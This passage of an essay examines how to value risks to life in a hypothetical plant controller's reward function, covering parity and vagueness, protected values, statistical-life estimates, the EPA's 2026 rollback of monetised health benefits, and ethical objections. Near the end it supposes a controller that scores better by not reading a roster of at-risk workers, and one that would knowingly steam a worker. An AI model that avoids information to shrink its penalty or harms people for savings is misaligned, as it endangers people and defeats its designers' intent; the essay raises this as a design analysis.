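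Chang uses "incommensurable" more narrowly, for things with no common unit of measurement. People can still rank such things. Nobody has a unit for the pleasure of watching television or of falling in love, but most people could say which is better.

Chang thinks that many hard cases are comparable, and that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that one small change in one respect can't make comparable artists incomparable. If that holds for every step back up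 the series, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

Chang admits that the step about small changes has exceptions. Suppose one policy gives two people well-being of 10 and 9, and another gives them 9 and 10. If one person's well-being can't be weighed against the other's, the policies are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second policy to 10 makes that policy better than the first for one person and worse for nobody, so a small change has made the policies comparable. This exception matters for a plant, where a shutdown costs some people money and an accident kills others.

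John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, argues that "better" is vague, as "red" and "bald" are. A vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose the acceptable meanings of "better" for the plant correspond to values per death from $3 million to $30 million. The break-even value of $10 million lies inside that range, so the shutdown is better on some meanings and worse on others. Cutting its cost by $1,000 lowers the break-even value only to $9.99 million, which is why the small improvement didn't settle the matter. If the shutdown cost $100,000, the break-even value would be $1 million and shutting down would be better on every meaning.

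Broome once argued more generally that vagueness leaves no room for true incomparability. His argument relied on the principle that, in any comparison, if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y isn't definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, in which someone choosing a holiday cares only about whether the country is large. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Applying the principle to France and Ireland implies that France is definitely large, but applying it to France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

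His remaining case rests mostly on choices made in sequence. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French forces in Britain. He turns down a fairly safe passage, then takes a more dangerous one the next day, when it is the only one left. If staying is incomparable with both passages, neither choice was wrong, even though he could have had the safer passage. If "better" is only vague, at least one of his choices was a mistake under every precise meaning of the word.

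A controller could do the same. Suppose that on Monday it can shut the plant down for $1 million and avoid a risky test on Friday, but it keeps the plant running. On Tuesday, with the test still ahead, it shuts the plant down for $1.1 million. A controller that uses the same value per death on both days can't pay the extra $100,000 this way, because any value that justifies the more expensive shutdown also justifies the cheaper one.

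Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but she objects that people can settle a vague question by decree. If a man is borderline bald, they can agree to call him bald, and nothing is left to find out. But declaring banking a better career than interior design doesn't settle which is better. A regulator who declares that a death counts for $10 million is in much the same position, since people will go on asking whether the figure is right. This suggests that vagueness isn't the whole explanation, although it doesn't determine what the controller should do.

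### What a single reward leaves out

If people just don't know their own preferences, one correct reward may exist, and the designer can give probabilities to several candidates until better evidence arrives. If "better" is vague, the designer has a set of acceptable rewards, one for each precise meaning of the word. Picking one is arbitrary, and the others may rank a particular action differently. But a controller that sticks to the chosen reward never takes an action if every acceptable reward ranks the same alternative above it.

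Parity and incomparability are harder to handle because both violate completeness, the axiom that a person can rank any two options or finds them equally good. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that no objective function can always represent human decisions. His argument applies most strongly to systems that infer rewards from choices. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, such a system would usually infer that she likes the pie at least as much as the sorbet, but she may find them on a par and have just picked one.

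Goodman's argument rules out representing these preferences faithfully with a single number, but other kinds of mathematics may still work. Rabinowicz leaves open giving each option a list of numbers. Eckersley proposes an objective that ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The controller needs a rule for the unranked pairs, and he suggests several, none of which he considers ideal, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action. At the plant, doing nothing means continuing to run and accepting the risk, so it amounts to choosing one of the options. Asking a person is better if there is time, but the operator may not be able to decide either.

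### Taboo trade-offs

People who refuse to trade often have no trouble deciding. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), observe that people are offended, not just confused, when asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied this reaction in experiments. In one, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a child's life or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the child after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. Putting a price on something sacred provoked moral outrage and what the researchers call moral cleansing, in which people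 try to reaffirm the value that the trade violated.

These results make refusals in a survey hard to interpret. A respondent who thinks it is shameful even to consider a price has a reason to refuse quickly, whatever she would do with a real budget. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept such trades once someone presents them as routine or tragic. Respondents might therefore answer a question that weighs the cost of a shutdown against a hospital's budget, even if a question about dollars per death would only make them angry. According to *What's bad is easy*, a later article on taboo values, the taboo typically arises when people are asked to express a value in an unfamiliar measure such as dollars. Some people who refuse may therefore be objecting to money as the measure, and would trade one risk to life against another.

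### Protected values

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied "protected values", which a person won't give up for any benefit, however large. In five experiments published in 1997, they asked people about trade-offs and about how much they would pay to protect things such as endangered species. When people refused to trade a value, they also tended to say that the amount of harm made no difference. They got angry at the thought of trading it, and tended to deny that such trades were ever necessary.

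A protected value, taken literally, is infinite. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) points out that if one person in a survey would pay an infinite sum to save a forest, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If another person places infinite value on what the money would otherwise buy, the survey cannot support any decision.

Baron and Leshner tested whether people who say they would never trade an outcome for any benefit mean it. They read 13 situations to 50 students, including clear-cutting an old forest and exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. In 57% of answers, the students said that no benefit could justify the action. The interviewer then asked them to try to think of one that would. They could do so for about half of these answers but withdrew only about a tenth of them. In another experiment, people faced a choice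 between cuts to two programmes, both of which they had called protected. They could choose a cut, and they could also call either cut morally wrong or say that such choices can always be avoided. In about two thirds of these conflicts, they called neither cut morally wrong.

In the experiment most relevant to a controller, 49 people acted as a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms were stomach aches, the death of one in every million people who ate it, and the extinction of one or several wild species. The benefits ranged from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each pairing of a harm and a benefit, people judged 16 combinations of probabilities. They also said whether they would accept the wheat if the risk was low enough, or only if it did no harm. Baron and Leshner counted an answer as protected if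 the person would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would reject it even then.

| Chance of harm | Approval, value not protected, benefit certain | Approval, value not protected, 10% chance of benefit | Approval, value protected, benefit certain | Approval, value protected, 10% chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 49% | 43% | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 38% | 28% | 8% |
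| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 23% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 13% | 8% | 1% |

People who had said that they would accept no harm approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the risk was 1 in 10 million. Many protected values were therefore not absolute, but more than half of the answers at that risk still weren't approvals. The figures combine all four harms, so they don't isolate views about deaths. People saw all 16 combinations on one screen, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers.

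A further experiment varied the number of harmful events from 1 to 125 as well as their probability. Its 52 participants judged ten issues, including refusing life-saving surgery to someone who couldn't pay. Those with protected values accepted the action more than half the time when it had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a single harmful event. They accepted it less often as the number of events rose, even though people with protected values usually say the amount of harm doesn't matter.

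### Crossing a road

These results are relevant to continuity, the axiom under which a small enough chance of a very bad outcome can be worth taking. Many people who say that no sum of money could compensate for death would still take the small risk of crossing a street for a $10 note.

The two attitudes can be perfectly consistent. Let u(w) be the utility of being alive with wealth w, and let death have a utility of 0. A person accepts a risk p of dying in return for an extra sum x if

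(1 − p) × u(w + x) ≥ u(w)

Suppose a person's present life has a utility of 0.8, death has a utility of 0, and no amount of money could raise her utility above 1. Then no sum would persuade her to take a risk of death above 20%, since an 80% chance of living with a utility of 1 has an expected utility of 0.8, the same as her present life. But if an extra $10 raises her utility to 0.8000001, the money is worth a risk of death of about 1 in 8 million. She satisfies continuity, and she is right that no sum could compensate for certain death.

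The same reasoning can apply to the deaths of strangers. If a stranger's death counts as −1 and all the money in the world could add at most 0.5, she would refuse any sum for a certain death but still accept small risks of death for money. A controller that charges a constant $10 million per death doesn't represent her preferences, because it would accept a certain death to save $11 million. Her utilities are finite but not proportional to money.

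Another possible explanation of the wheat results, which Baron and Leshner raise, is that people treat tiny risks as zero. The results don't fit this very well. If people had treated a 1 in 10 million risk as zero, even a 10% chance of benefit should have been worth taking, but approval among those with protected values fell from 43% to 13%. Some may have disliked engineered wheat for other reasons, since approval also fell among people without protected values. The effect of the number of events is also hard to explain if people either ignored a risk completely or treated any harm as infinitely bad. Ignoring small risks would be a bad rule for a controller in any case, because it could divide a 1 in 10,000 risk into a hundred risks of about 1 in a million and ignore each one.

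Some people may also see causing a certain death and imposing a small risk as different kinds of act. Baron and Leshner cite earlier findings that protected values concern actions more than results. People with such values are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. For these people, the badness of a death depends partly on how it came about. A designer could represent this by assigning different numbers to deaths that the controller knowingly causes and deaths from risks it took. But repeatedly taking small risks makes some deaths nearly certain, and the designer would have to decide when this counts as knowingly causing a death.

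For many people, the evidence favours a finite trade-off, though their refusals show that it may be a steep one. The evidence is weaker for those who refused the wheat at every level of risk. They may cross roads too, but a pedestrian mainly risks her own life for her own benefit, while a plant's neighbours bear a risk that somebody else chose. Crossing the road also reveals little about the size of the trade-off. If crossing carries a 1 in 10 million risk of death, a person who knowingly accepts it for $10 values her life at no more than $100 million. She may value it at much less, and the limit depends on a probability that hardly any pedestrian has estimated.

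## How a money value is derived from small risks of death

Dividing the pedestrian's $10 by her risk of death gave an upper limit of $100 million on the value she puts on her life. Governments use the same kind of division, with better data, to find a money value per death for their safety rules. This value, called the value of a statistical life (VSL), is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.

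Suppose 100,000 people live with a hazard that gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $90 to remove it. Then

VSL = $90 ÷ (1/100,000) = $9 million

The group would pay $9 million altogether, and removing the hazard would prevent one death on average. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance who would have died. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody would have died that year even if the hazard had remained.

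The same calculation applies to the plant decision. If 100,000 people live near the plant, keeping it running adds 0.1 expected deaths among them, or an extra risk of 1 in a million each. At the same rate, each neighbour would pay $9 to avoid that risk. Together they would pay $900,000, which is less than the $1 million cost of a shutdown, so a controller using this VSL keeps the plant running. The method adds up what individuals would pay to reduce their own risks, so it gives the same total whether 1,000 people die together or one at a time in different places.

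### A rate for small risks

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* stresses that the VSL isn't the value of a human life. It defends the method and was written by economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute.

Someone who pays $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death hasn't agreed to die for $9 million, because people want more money for each additional unit of risk as the risk grows. Similarly, someone who works an extra hour for $40 hasn't offered to work all 8,760 hours of the year for $350,400, because each further hour leaves less time for everything else. Most people also don't have $9 million to pay to avoid certain death.

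This limits how a controller can use the number. A risk of 1 in a million spread over a town is close to the situations that produced the $9 million figure. But if the controller detects a maintenance worker inside a building it is about to flood with steam, the risk is large and falls on one identifiable person, so the $90 payments are no guide to whether it should proceed.

### Wealth and starting risk

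A simple model shows why the VSL differs between people. Let p be someone's chance of dying this year and w their wealth. Let u(w) be the utility of that wealth if they live, and v(w) its utility if they die, which comes from leaving money to their heirs. Their expected utility is

(1 − p) × u(w) + p × v(w)

Cutting the risk by a small amount raises expected utility by that amount times u(w) − v(w). Paying a small sum lowers it by the sum times the average utility of an extra dollar. The most the person would pay is the sum at which the two changes cancel out, so

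VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

Here u′ and v′ are the utility of one extra dollar if the person lives and if the person dies, respectively. The numerator is the utility the person loses by dying, and the denominator is the average utility of an extra dollar.

Greater wealth increases the numerator of the VSL, provided money benefits people more while they are alive than it benefits their heirs. It also reduces the denominator, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has plenty, so the VSL rises with wealth. A higher starting risk of death also raises the VSL by reducing the denominator, since a person who is more likely to die has less use for money and gives it up more readily.

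For example, if we ignore heirs and let u be the square root of wealth, the formula becomes VSL = 2w/(1 − p). At a low starting risk, someone with $2 million to spend over a lifetime has a VSL of about $4 million, and someone with $4 million has a VSL of about $8 million. Raising the starting risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the VSL by less than 1%, while raising it to 1 in 2 roughly doubles the VSL. Linnerooth's result that the sum grows without limit applies as the starting risk approaches certainty. For a plant's neighbours, whose risk of dying in any one year is usually low, wealth affects the VSL far more than the starting risk does.

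The square root is only an illustration, and real VSLs seem to rise less steeply with income. A 2003 review by the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy estimated that a 10% higher income is associated with a 5 to 6% higher VSL. US agencies still generally apply one national average regardless of income, partly for moral reasons.

### Estimates from wages

Many estimates come from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. An economist collects data on thousands of workers and fits an equation such as

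ln(wage) = a + b × (fatal risk) + c × (injury risk) + d × (other characteristics) + error

Fatal risk is the number of deaths a year per 100,000 workers in the person's industry and occupation. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the wage, b is roughly the proportional increase in pay that goes with one more death per 100,000. If b is 0.002 and the average worker earns $50,000 a year, workers earn an extra $100 a year for an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death, so the VSL is $100 × 100,000, or $10 million.

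The other characteristics usually include education, experience, union membership, region and type of work, all of which affect pay. Many studies also control for the compensation that injured workers receive. Without enough controls, the estimate of extra pay for danger can include extra pay for noise or night shifts.

People who could earn more can afford to give up some pay for a safer job, which causes an error in the opposite direction. If the economist can't observe their earning ability, safe jobs look well paid and the estimate of b is too low. In a 2012 article, Thomas Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues partly corrected for this by following the same workers over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people. Their estimates of the value of a statistical life ran from about $4 million to $10 million.

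The workers who mind danger least are also the most willing to do dangerous work, so their extra pay probably understates what a more cautious person would want. Some may be better than others at avoiding accidents, so they face less risk than the average for their job and can accept a smaller premium.

The calculation also assumes that workers know the risks. Suppose a job adds a risk of death of 2 in 100,000, but workers believe it adds 1 in 100,000 and accept it for an extra $100. The economist divides $100 by the true risk and gets $5 million, although the workers traded money for risk at a rate of $10 million per expected death. If workers overestimate the risk, the economist's figure is too high.

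Publication bias could be a larger problem. Theory predicts that b is positive, so researchers who find a negative or statistically insignificant estimate may not report it. In 2012, Hristos Doucouliagos and colleagues estimated that correcting for this bias would cut the average VSL from wage studies by 70 to 80%.

Viscusi disputed the size of that correction in 2018. He argued that it was so large because it relied on only the best estimate from each study, and choosing a "best" estimate can introduce more bias. Using every reported estimate, he calculated a corrected average of $8.1 million, or $11.4 million for studies that used the US government's detailed census of deaths at work. The corresponding averages from the best estimates alone were $3.5 million and $4.4 million. He has a good reason to prefer the full set, but the disagreement matters for the plant decision because the break-even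 value is $10 million, and only the $11.4 million average is high enough to justify shutting the plant down.

### Estimates from surveys, and official figures

The other main source is surveys of how much people would pay for a given cut in risk. The VSL is the average amount divided by the cut. The survey biases described earlier also affect the result. A recent review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, mentioned by Resources for the Future, compared 277 VSL studies covering 49 countries.

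Governments choose official values from this research and update them for inflation and often for income growth. Each figure below is in the prices of the year shown.

| Body | Value per death | Money of |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $13.2 million | 2023 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, central estimate in its guidelines | $7.4 million | 2006 |
| Australian government | A$5.87 million | 2025 |
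| European Union railway safety, average across countries | €3.27 million | 2016 |

Inflation had raised the Environmental Protection Agency's figure to about $11.7 million, according to Lubin in *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*. A controller using either US agency's up-to-date figure would shut the plant down, while one using the Australian or European figure would keep it running.

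The national figures behind the European average range from €1.7 million in Bulgaria to €6.5 million in Luxembourg, which is consistent with the VSL rising with income. Two identical reactors on opposite sides of a border could therefore respond differently to the same fault.

### The value of a year of life

The VSL treats the death of a healthy 30-year-old and that of an 85-year-old alike. An alternative is the value of a statistical life year (VSLY), which puts a price on each year of expected life. The usual way to get it is to treat the VSL as the sum of the values of a person's remaining years, with later years discounted at a rate r. For someone with L years left,

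VSL = VSLY × [1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)ᴸ]

With 40 years left and a discount rate of 3%, the bracket adds up to 23.1, so a VSL of $9 million implies a VSLY of about $389,000. Without discounting, the bracket is 40 and the VSLY is $225,000. At 10%, the bracket is 9.8 and the VSLY is about $920,000. A higher discount rate raises the VSLY because distant years count for less, so nearer years must make up more of the fixed total.

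*Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by Viscusi that estimates the VSLY from US labour market data. Viscusi derives the VSLY from the VSL and also estimates the value of a discounted year directly with a new method, which gives larger results. Using death rates by industry and occupation, he estimates $600,000 to $800,000 a year at a 3% discount rate. Age-adjusted death rates give somewhat lower estimates. As in the example, a 10% rate more than doubles the VSLY.

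At $600,000 to $800,000 a year, 40 years of life would be worth about $14 million to $18 million, more than the official US figures. A measure that gives someone five more years would be worth only about $2.7 million to $3.7 million. For a reactor accident, the choice between the VSL and the VSLY would matter most for cancers that appear late in life. Someone who dies of such a cancer at 80 loses fewer years than someone the accident kills at 30, so a controller using the VSLY would give the death at 80 a smaller penalty.

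### The EPA's decision of January 2026

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across). The EPA made the change with a rule on gas turbines, whose nitrogen oxide emissions help form both pollutants. The change affects much more than turbines because, according to Resources for the Future, preventing deaths from these two pollutants has provided most of the benefits of all US federal regulation in recent decades.

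The EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives uncertainty as the agency's reason, arguing that earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision". It lists doubts about how many deaths a given concentration of pollution causes, how to value those deaths, and which discount rates to use. It particularly criticizes a shortcut that multiplies tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, even though a ton released near a city can harm far more people than a ton released in a desert. The EPA says it will keep estimating emissions but won't attach money values to their health effects until it has enough confidence in the modelling. It also promises peer review of any new methods.

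The same analysis estimates that the turbine rule will save operators a net $34 million to $87 million, at a 3% discount rate, but gives no dollar figure for health effects. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that a 2024 proposal to tighten the turbine standards came with an estimate of up to $670 million in health benefits.

Marshall Burke, an environmental economist at Stanford, said the administration was putting "zero value on human life". Viscusi called it unprecedented to use a zero value for expected lives saved (Carrier Management, 2026). The EPA rejected the charge. Its spokeswoman Brigit Hirsch said of the health effects that "Dollars and cents don't define their worth". Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits. Another spokesperson told Bloomberg that not monetising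 an effect doesn't mean ignoring it (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*).

The critics are right that leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit total gives the same result as counting it as worth nothing. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, similarly says in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that health benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore because industry's costs still have one.

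But the law allows an agency to consider deaths without including them in the total. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set turbine standards based on the best proven technology, taking cost into account (Mondaq, 2026). A federal court held in 1973 that this didn't require a quantified comparison of costs and benefits. Agencies make these comparisons because of presidential orders that began under Carter and Reagan. According to his law firm, Bracewell (2026), former senior EPA air official Jeff Holmstead told Axios that neither the Act nor any court decision requires the agency to monetise benefits.

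A harm left out of a controller's reward function has no effect on what the controller does unless the designer adds a separate limit. An engineer who omits deaths because their value is too uncertain, and adds no such limit, has therefore given them a value of zero.

Uncertainty is a better reason to report a range than to omit a value. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, told Bloomberg that the agency could give a range, as it had done before. Resources for the Future notes that the EPA's software already calculates ranges for the number of deaths and their value. It adds that the turbine analysis devotes only a few lines to uncertainty about costs, yet still reports them in dollars. The institute's economists helped build the methods they are defending, but this inconsistency is plain in the EPA's own document.

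The EPA's doubts are more convincing where the air already meets national standards, because the effects of low concentrations are harder to measure. Resources for the Future replies that expert reviews support a straight-line relationship between fine particles and deaths, with no safe threshold. Even if they are wrong, the error would be mainly in the estimated number of deaths, and changing the VSL wouldn't correct it.

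The EPA took the same approach when it repealed stricter limits on toxic emissions from coal plants in February 2026. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the agency had earlier estimated the limits would bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, at a cost of $860 million. On those figures, costs exceeded benefits even with health given a money value, so monetising benefits would have supported the repeal and doesn't always favour stricter rules.

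In March, environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both asked a federal appeals court to review the turbine rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). By August, the EPA had extended its approach to other pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, and had stopped estimating the number of lives saved, according to the Mother Jones opinion article *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026). If that is correct, Zeldin's assurance is hard to believe, because officials can't give much weight to lives saved without estimating how many there are.

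In September, the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. EPA (2026) puts the savings at up to $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost through the repeal are worth more than twice the EPA's estimated savings. It projects 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 from the repeal combined with the rollback of vehicle standards, including some changes that the EPA has only proposed. This projection relies on the kind of modelling that the EPA now considers too uncertain to use.

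## Ethical arguments for and against pricing a risk to life

The EPA's spokeswoman defended leaving health out of the calculations by saying that dollars and cents don't define the worth of people's health. But philosophers usually make this point because they think people deserve more protection than a price would give them. Some philosophers object to any price, and others object only to how economists calculate it.

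### Price and dignity

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguishes things that have a price, which can be replaced by something equivalent, from things that have dignity, which cannot. Kant thought that persons have dignity because they can act morally, so anyone who puts a price on a person, however high, has misunderstood what a person is. Someone who sets a controller's penalty at $10 million per death seems to make this mistake, since the controller then treats a death and a $10 million loss as equivalent.

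The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a modern version of the argument against pricing in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use tools, admire paintings and respect other people, and buying and selling suits only the things they use. Respecting people who live near an industrial plant includes giving them a say in the risks they live with. A survey of what each would pay, as a private consumer, to reduce those risks doesn't give them that say, so the objection applies however high the price is set.

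The usual reply comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the phrase "value of statistical life" in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) recounts that Schelling left the worth of a human life to moralists and asked what people would pay to lower their chance of dying. A neighbour who would pay $9 to remove a 1 in a million risk of her own death is putting a price on that reduction in risk, without anyone buying or selling her life.

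John Broome, who does not object to weighing lives, thinks this reply is an evasion. He argues that a risk of death is bad only because death is bad, so valuing the risk implies a value for the death. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome (2024) compares two threats to a population of similar people. Each will kill exactly one person if society does nothing, but the first will kill someone at random and the second will kill a known person. If all that matters is how many people live and how much money is left, stopping either threat is worth the same amount.

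If Broome is right, talking about risks instead of lives doesn't answer Kant. But Kant's distinction also concerns how people may treat one another, and in that respect running a plant that adds a tiny risk for everyone and supplies everyone with electricity can differ from killing one worker to save money. A controller with a fixed price per death would flood a building with steam while a worker was inside if the saving were large enough. A follower of Kant would forbid this however much it saved. That is a good reason to rule out certain acts, but it doesn't help a designer decide how much to spend on reducing a small risk.

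Viscusi has a different answer to people who find pricing demeaning. Early in his career he criticised official studies of American dams, which favoured building partly because they left out ecological damage that was hard to price. In his view, a money value gives health and safety an equal place in the decision. According to Banzhaf, the sociologist Marion Fourcade replies that this assumes decisions should be made by adding up costs and benefits, an assumption the public is entitled to reject. Viscusi's argument is stronger for a controller that maximises a reward, because such a controller, unlike a parliament, has no other way to decide.

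### Ignorance of who will die

Broome (1978) had attacked the move from lives to risks much earlier, on other grounds. *Trying to value a life* starts from economists' measure of a loss, the smallest payment that would fully compensate the person who suffers it. Leaving bequests aside, no payment compensates someone for immediate death, because the dead have no use for money. By this measure, a project that kills anyone has an unlimited cost. Yet a project that spares millions of people great suffering isn't automatically wrong because one person will die during it.

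The economist E. J. Mishan tried to avoid this difficulty by asking what payment people would accept before anyone knows who will die. Each person then faces only a risk and will accept a finite sum for it. Broome argues that ignorance can't turn an unlimited loss into a finite one. Suppose a computer has put the names of those who will die in a sealed box. If officials open the box, no payment is large enough and they must reject the project, but if they leave it shut they can approve it. In another of his cases, the government knows the names and keeps them secret so that it can compensate people cheaply. In a third, Mishan's method favours a project that will kill a thousand unknown people over one that will kill a single known person.

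The square-root example from the discussion of the VSL shows how fast the payment grows. Take people with $2 million each to spend, no heirs and no other risk of dying this year. Someone who faces an added risk p needs a payment x such that

(1 − p) × √(2,000,000 + x) = √2,000,000

Each row below has one expected death.

| People at risk | Risk to each | Payment each person needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
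| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $4 | $4 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | $469,000 | $4.7 million |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | $6 million | $12 million |
| 1 | Certain | No sum is enough | Unlimited |

Mishan defended pricing a risk to life by arguing that economists accept each person as the best judge of her own interest, so they must accept the sum she names for bearing the risk, even if she names it in ignorance. Broome answers that the government knows more than she does. It knows that somebody will die, though not who, and that no sum would be enough for that person.

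Judging people's prospects before the event has a better defence. Suppose that keeping a plant running saves each of its 100,000 neighbours $50 and exposes each to a 1 in a million risk that she would accept for $9. Every neighbour would choose this for herself. A government that refuses on their behalf overrides all of them and can't name anyone for whose sake it does so. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, accepts this kind of valuation when risks are small but rejects it when they are large, because money is worth less to a person the more likely she is to die. The table supports her, since the totals in its first two rows are close and a large difference appears only when the risk to each person is much greater.

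Unlike with most risks at a plant, the names in the sealed box already exist and officials choose not to look at them. This difference matters for a controller, although Broome thinks it is irrelevant. Suppose one of ten workers is in the building that is about to fill with steam, and a roster shows which one. A controller that used the payments in the table would count a cost of $4.7 million if it opened the valve before reading the roster, and an unlimited cost if it opened the valve afterwards, so it would score better by leaving the roster unread. A fixed penalty per death avoids this incentive, because the penalty is the same whatever information the controller has about the victim.

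Broome concludes that money is too weak a measure for death, which is a milder claim than his argument suggests. He doesn't claim that a life is infinitely valuable. If economists measured losses in roses, he points out, they would find that no number of roses makes up for any serious loss, but this would only show the limits of roses as a measure. The compensation test can only approve projects that leave nobody worse off. It can't condemn the others, so it doesn't help judge a project when people will die.

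In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) argues that a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is exactly 1/10,000 as bad as death. Multiplying the probability p of an accident by a penalty D in a reward function weights risk in the same way. His 1978 argument is therefore a reason not to calculate D from payments for large risks, but a designer can still use a finite D.

### Known victims

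The public often favors a known victim over unknown ones. Schelling gave the example of a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Strangers will send money for her, but few will be moved by a report that hospitals need a new tax to prevent a slight rise in deaths. Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, objects to treating the unknown victims as a mere sum of small risks, because each is as real a person as the girl.

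The girl's name and face may matter less than the danger she is in. Linnerooth points out that a ship lost at sea moves people whether or not anyone has a passenger list. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2005) explains this response by saying that people accept that they must die some day, but expect others to help them escape as long as they see a way out. The worker in the building has a way out because the controller can wait two minutes before opening the valve. Nobody can offer a similar escape to a person who will develop cancer in thirty years and whom no doctor can yet identify.

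This is a reason to attempt rescues, but it doesn't make the death of a known person worse than the death of an unknown one. Linnerooth also doubts that governments spend more on known victims. She cites costs of $10,000 per year of life saved by kidney transplants and $50,000 by home dialysis, when US agencies valued a statistical life at $300,000 to $1 million. If such a life has 30 years left, that range is $10,000 to $33,000 a year, which is not far from the costs for kidney patients.

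### Accepted and imposed risks

Many VSL estimates are based on the pay of workers who chose a dangerous job, while a plant's neighbours may not have agreed to the danger and may receive no pay for it. Consent often decides whether an act is permissible. For example, a surgeon may perform an operation on a patient who agrees but not on one who refuses. On this argument, a plant isn't entitled to impose a risk on a neighbour at the price a worker accepted for the same risk.

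A plant can't get consent from everyone it puts at risk. If any of 100,000 neighbours could veto a 1 in a million risk, no plant would run. Shutting down also imposes risks, and a patient whose breathing machine needs electricity could claim a veto too. Public consent therefore has to come through a process that doesn't require unanimity, such as elections, licensing hearings or bargaining over compensation. A worker's consent can also carry little moral weight, because he may have no other job offer or may not know how dangerous the job is.

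These replies rule out the veto, but whether the neighbour has a right to be free of the risk still affects how the designer should set the number. If she has that right, he should ask what payment she would accept to bear the risk. Otherwise, he should ask what she would pay to avoid it, which may be a smaller sum because her means limit what she can pay but not what she can demand. In the plant decision, the neighbours' payments of $9 each came to too little to justify a shutdown. If each would instead demand $18 to accept the risk, the total is $1.8 million and the controller shuts down the plant.

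Consent also affects who should get protection first. Linnerooth describes an oil-fired power station that can fund either cleaner smoke or a safer site for its workers. Each worker faces a higher risk than each neighbour, but there are so many neighbours that more years of life will be lost to the smoke in total. Counting years of life favours cleaning the smoke, and so does the argument from consent, since only the workers took the job. Someone who thinks the people in most danger should come first would spend the money on the workers.

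### Rich and poor

Because the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income, an unadjusted total gives less weight to a poorer person's death. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggested, as a first approximation, that the VSL is proportional to national income. Poor countries objected that this made one American worth about 20 Indians. After months of argument, the panel amended its summary for policymakers but left the passage in the main report.

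Broome thinks the governments misread that report, which said that values might need to be adjusted before being added up across countries. But he finds the same fault in the EPA's 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions, which makes no such adjustment and counts a Swiss life for about as much as 20 Bangladeshi ones. An extra dollar does more good to a poor person than to a rich one, so when a poor person will pay only a little for safety, that shows how much she needs the money, not that her life is less valuable.

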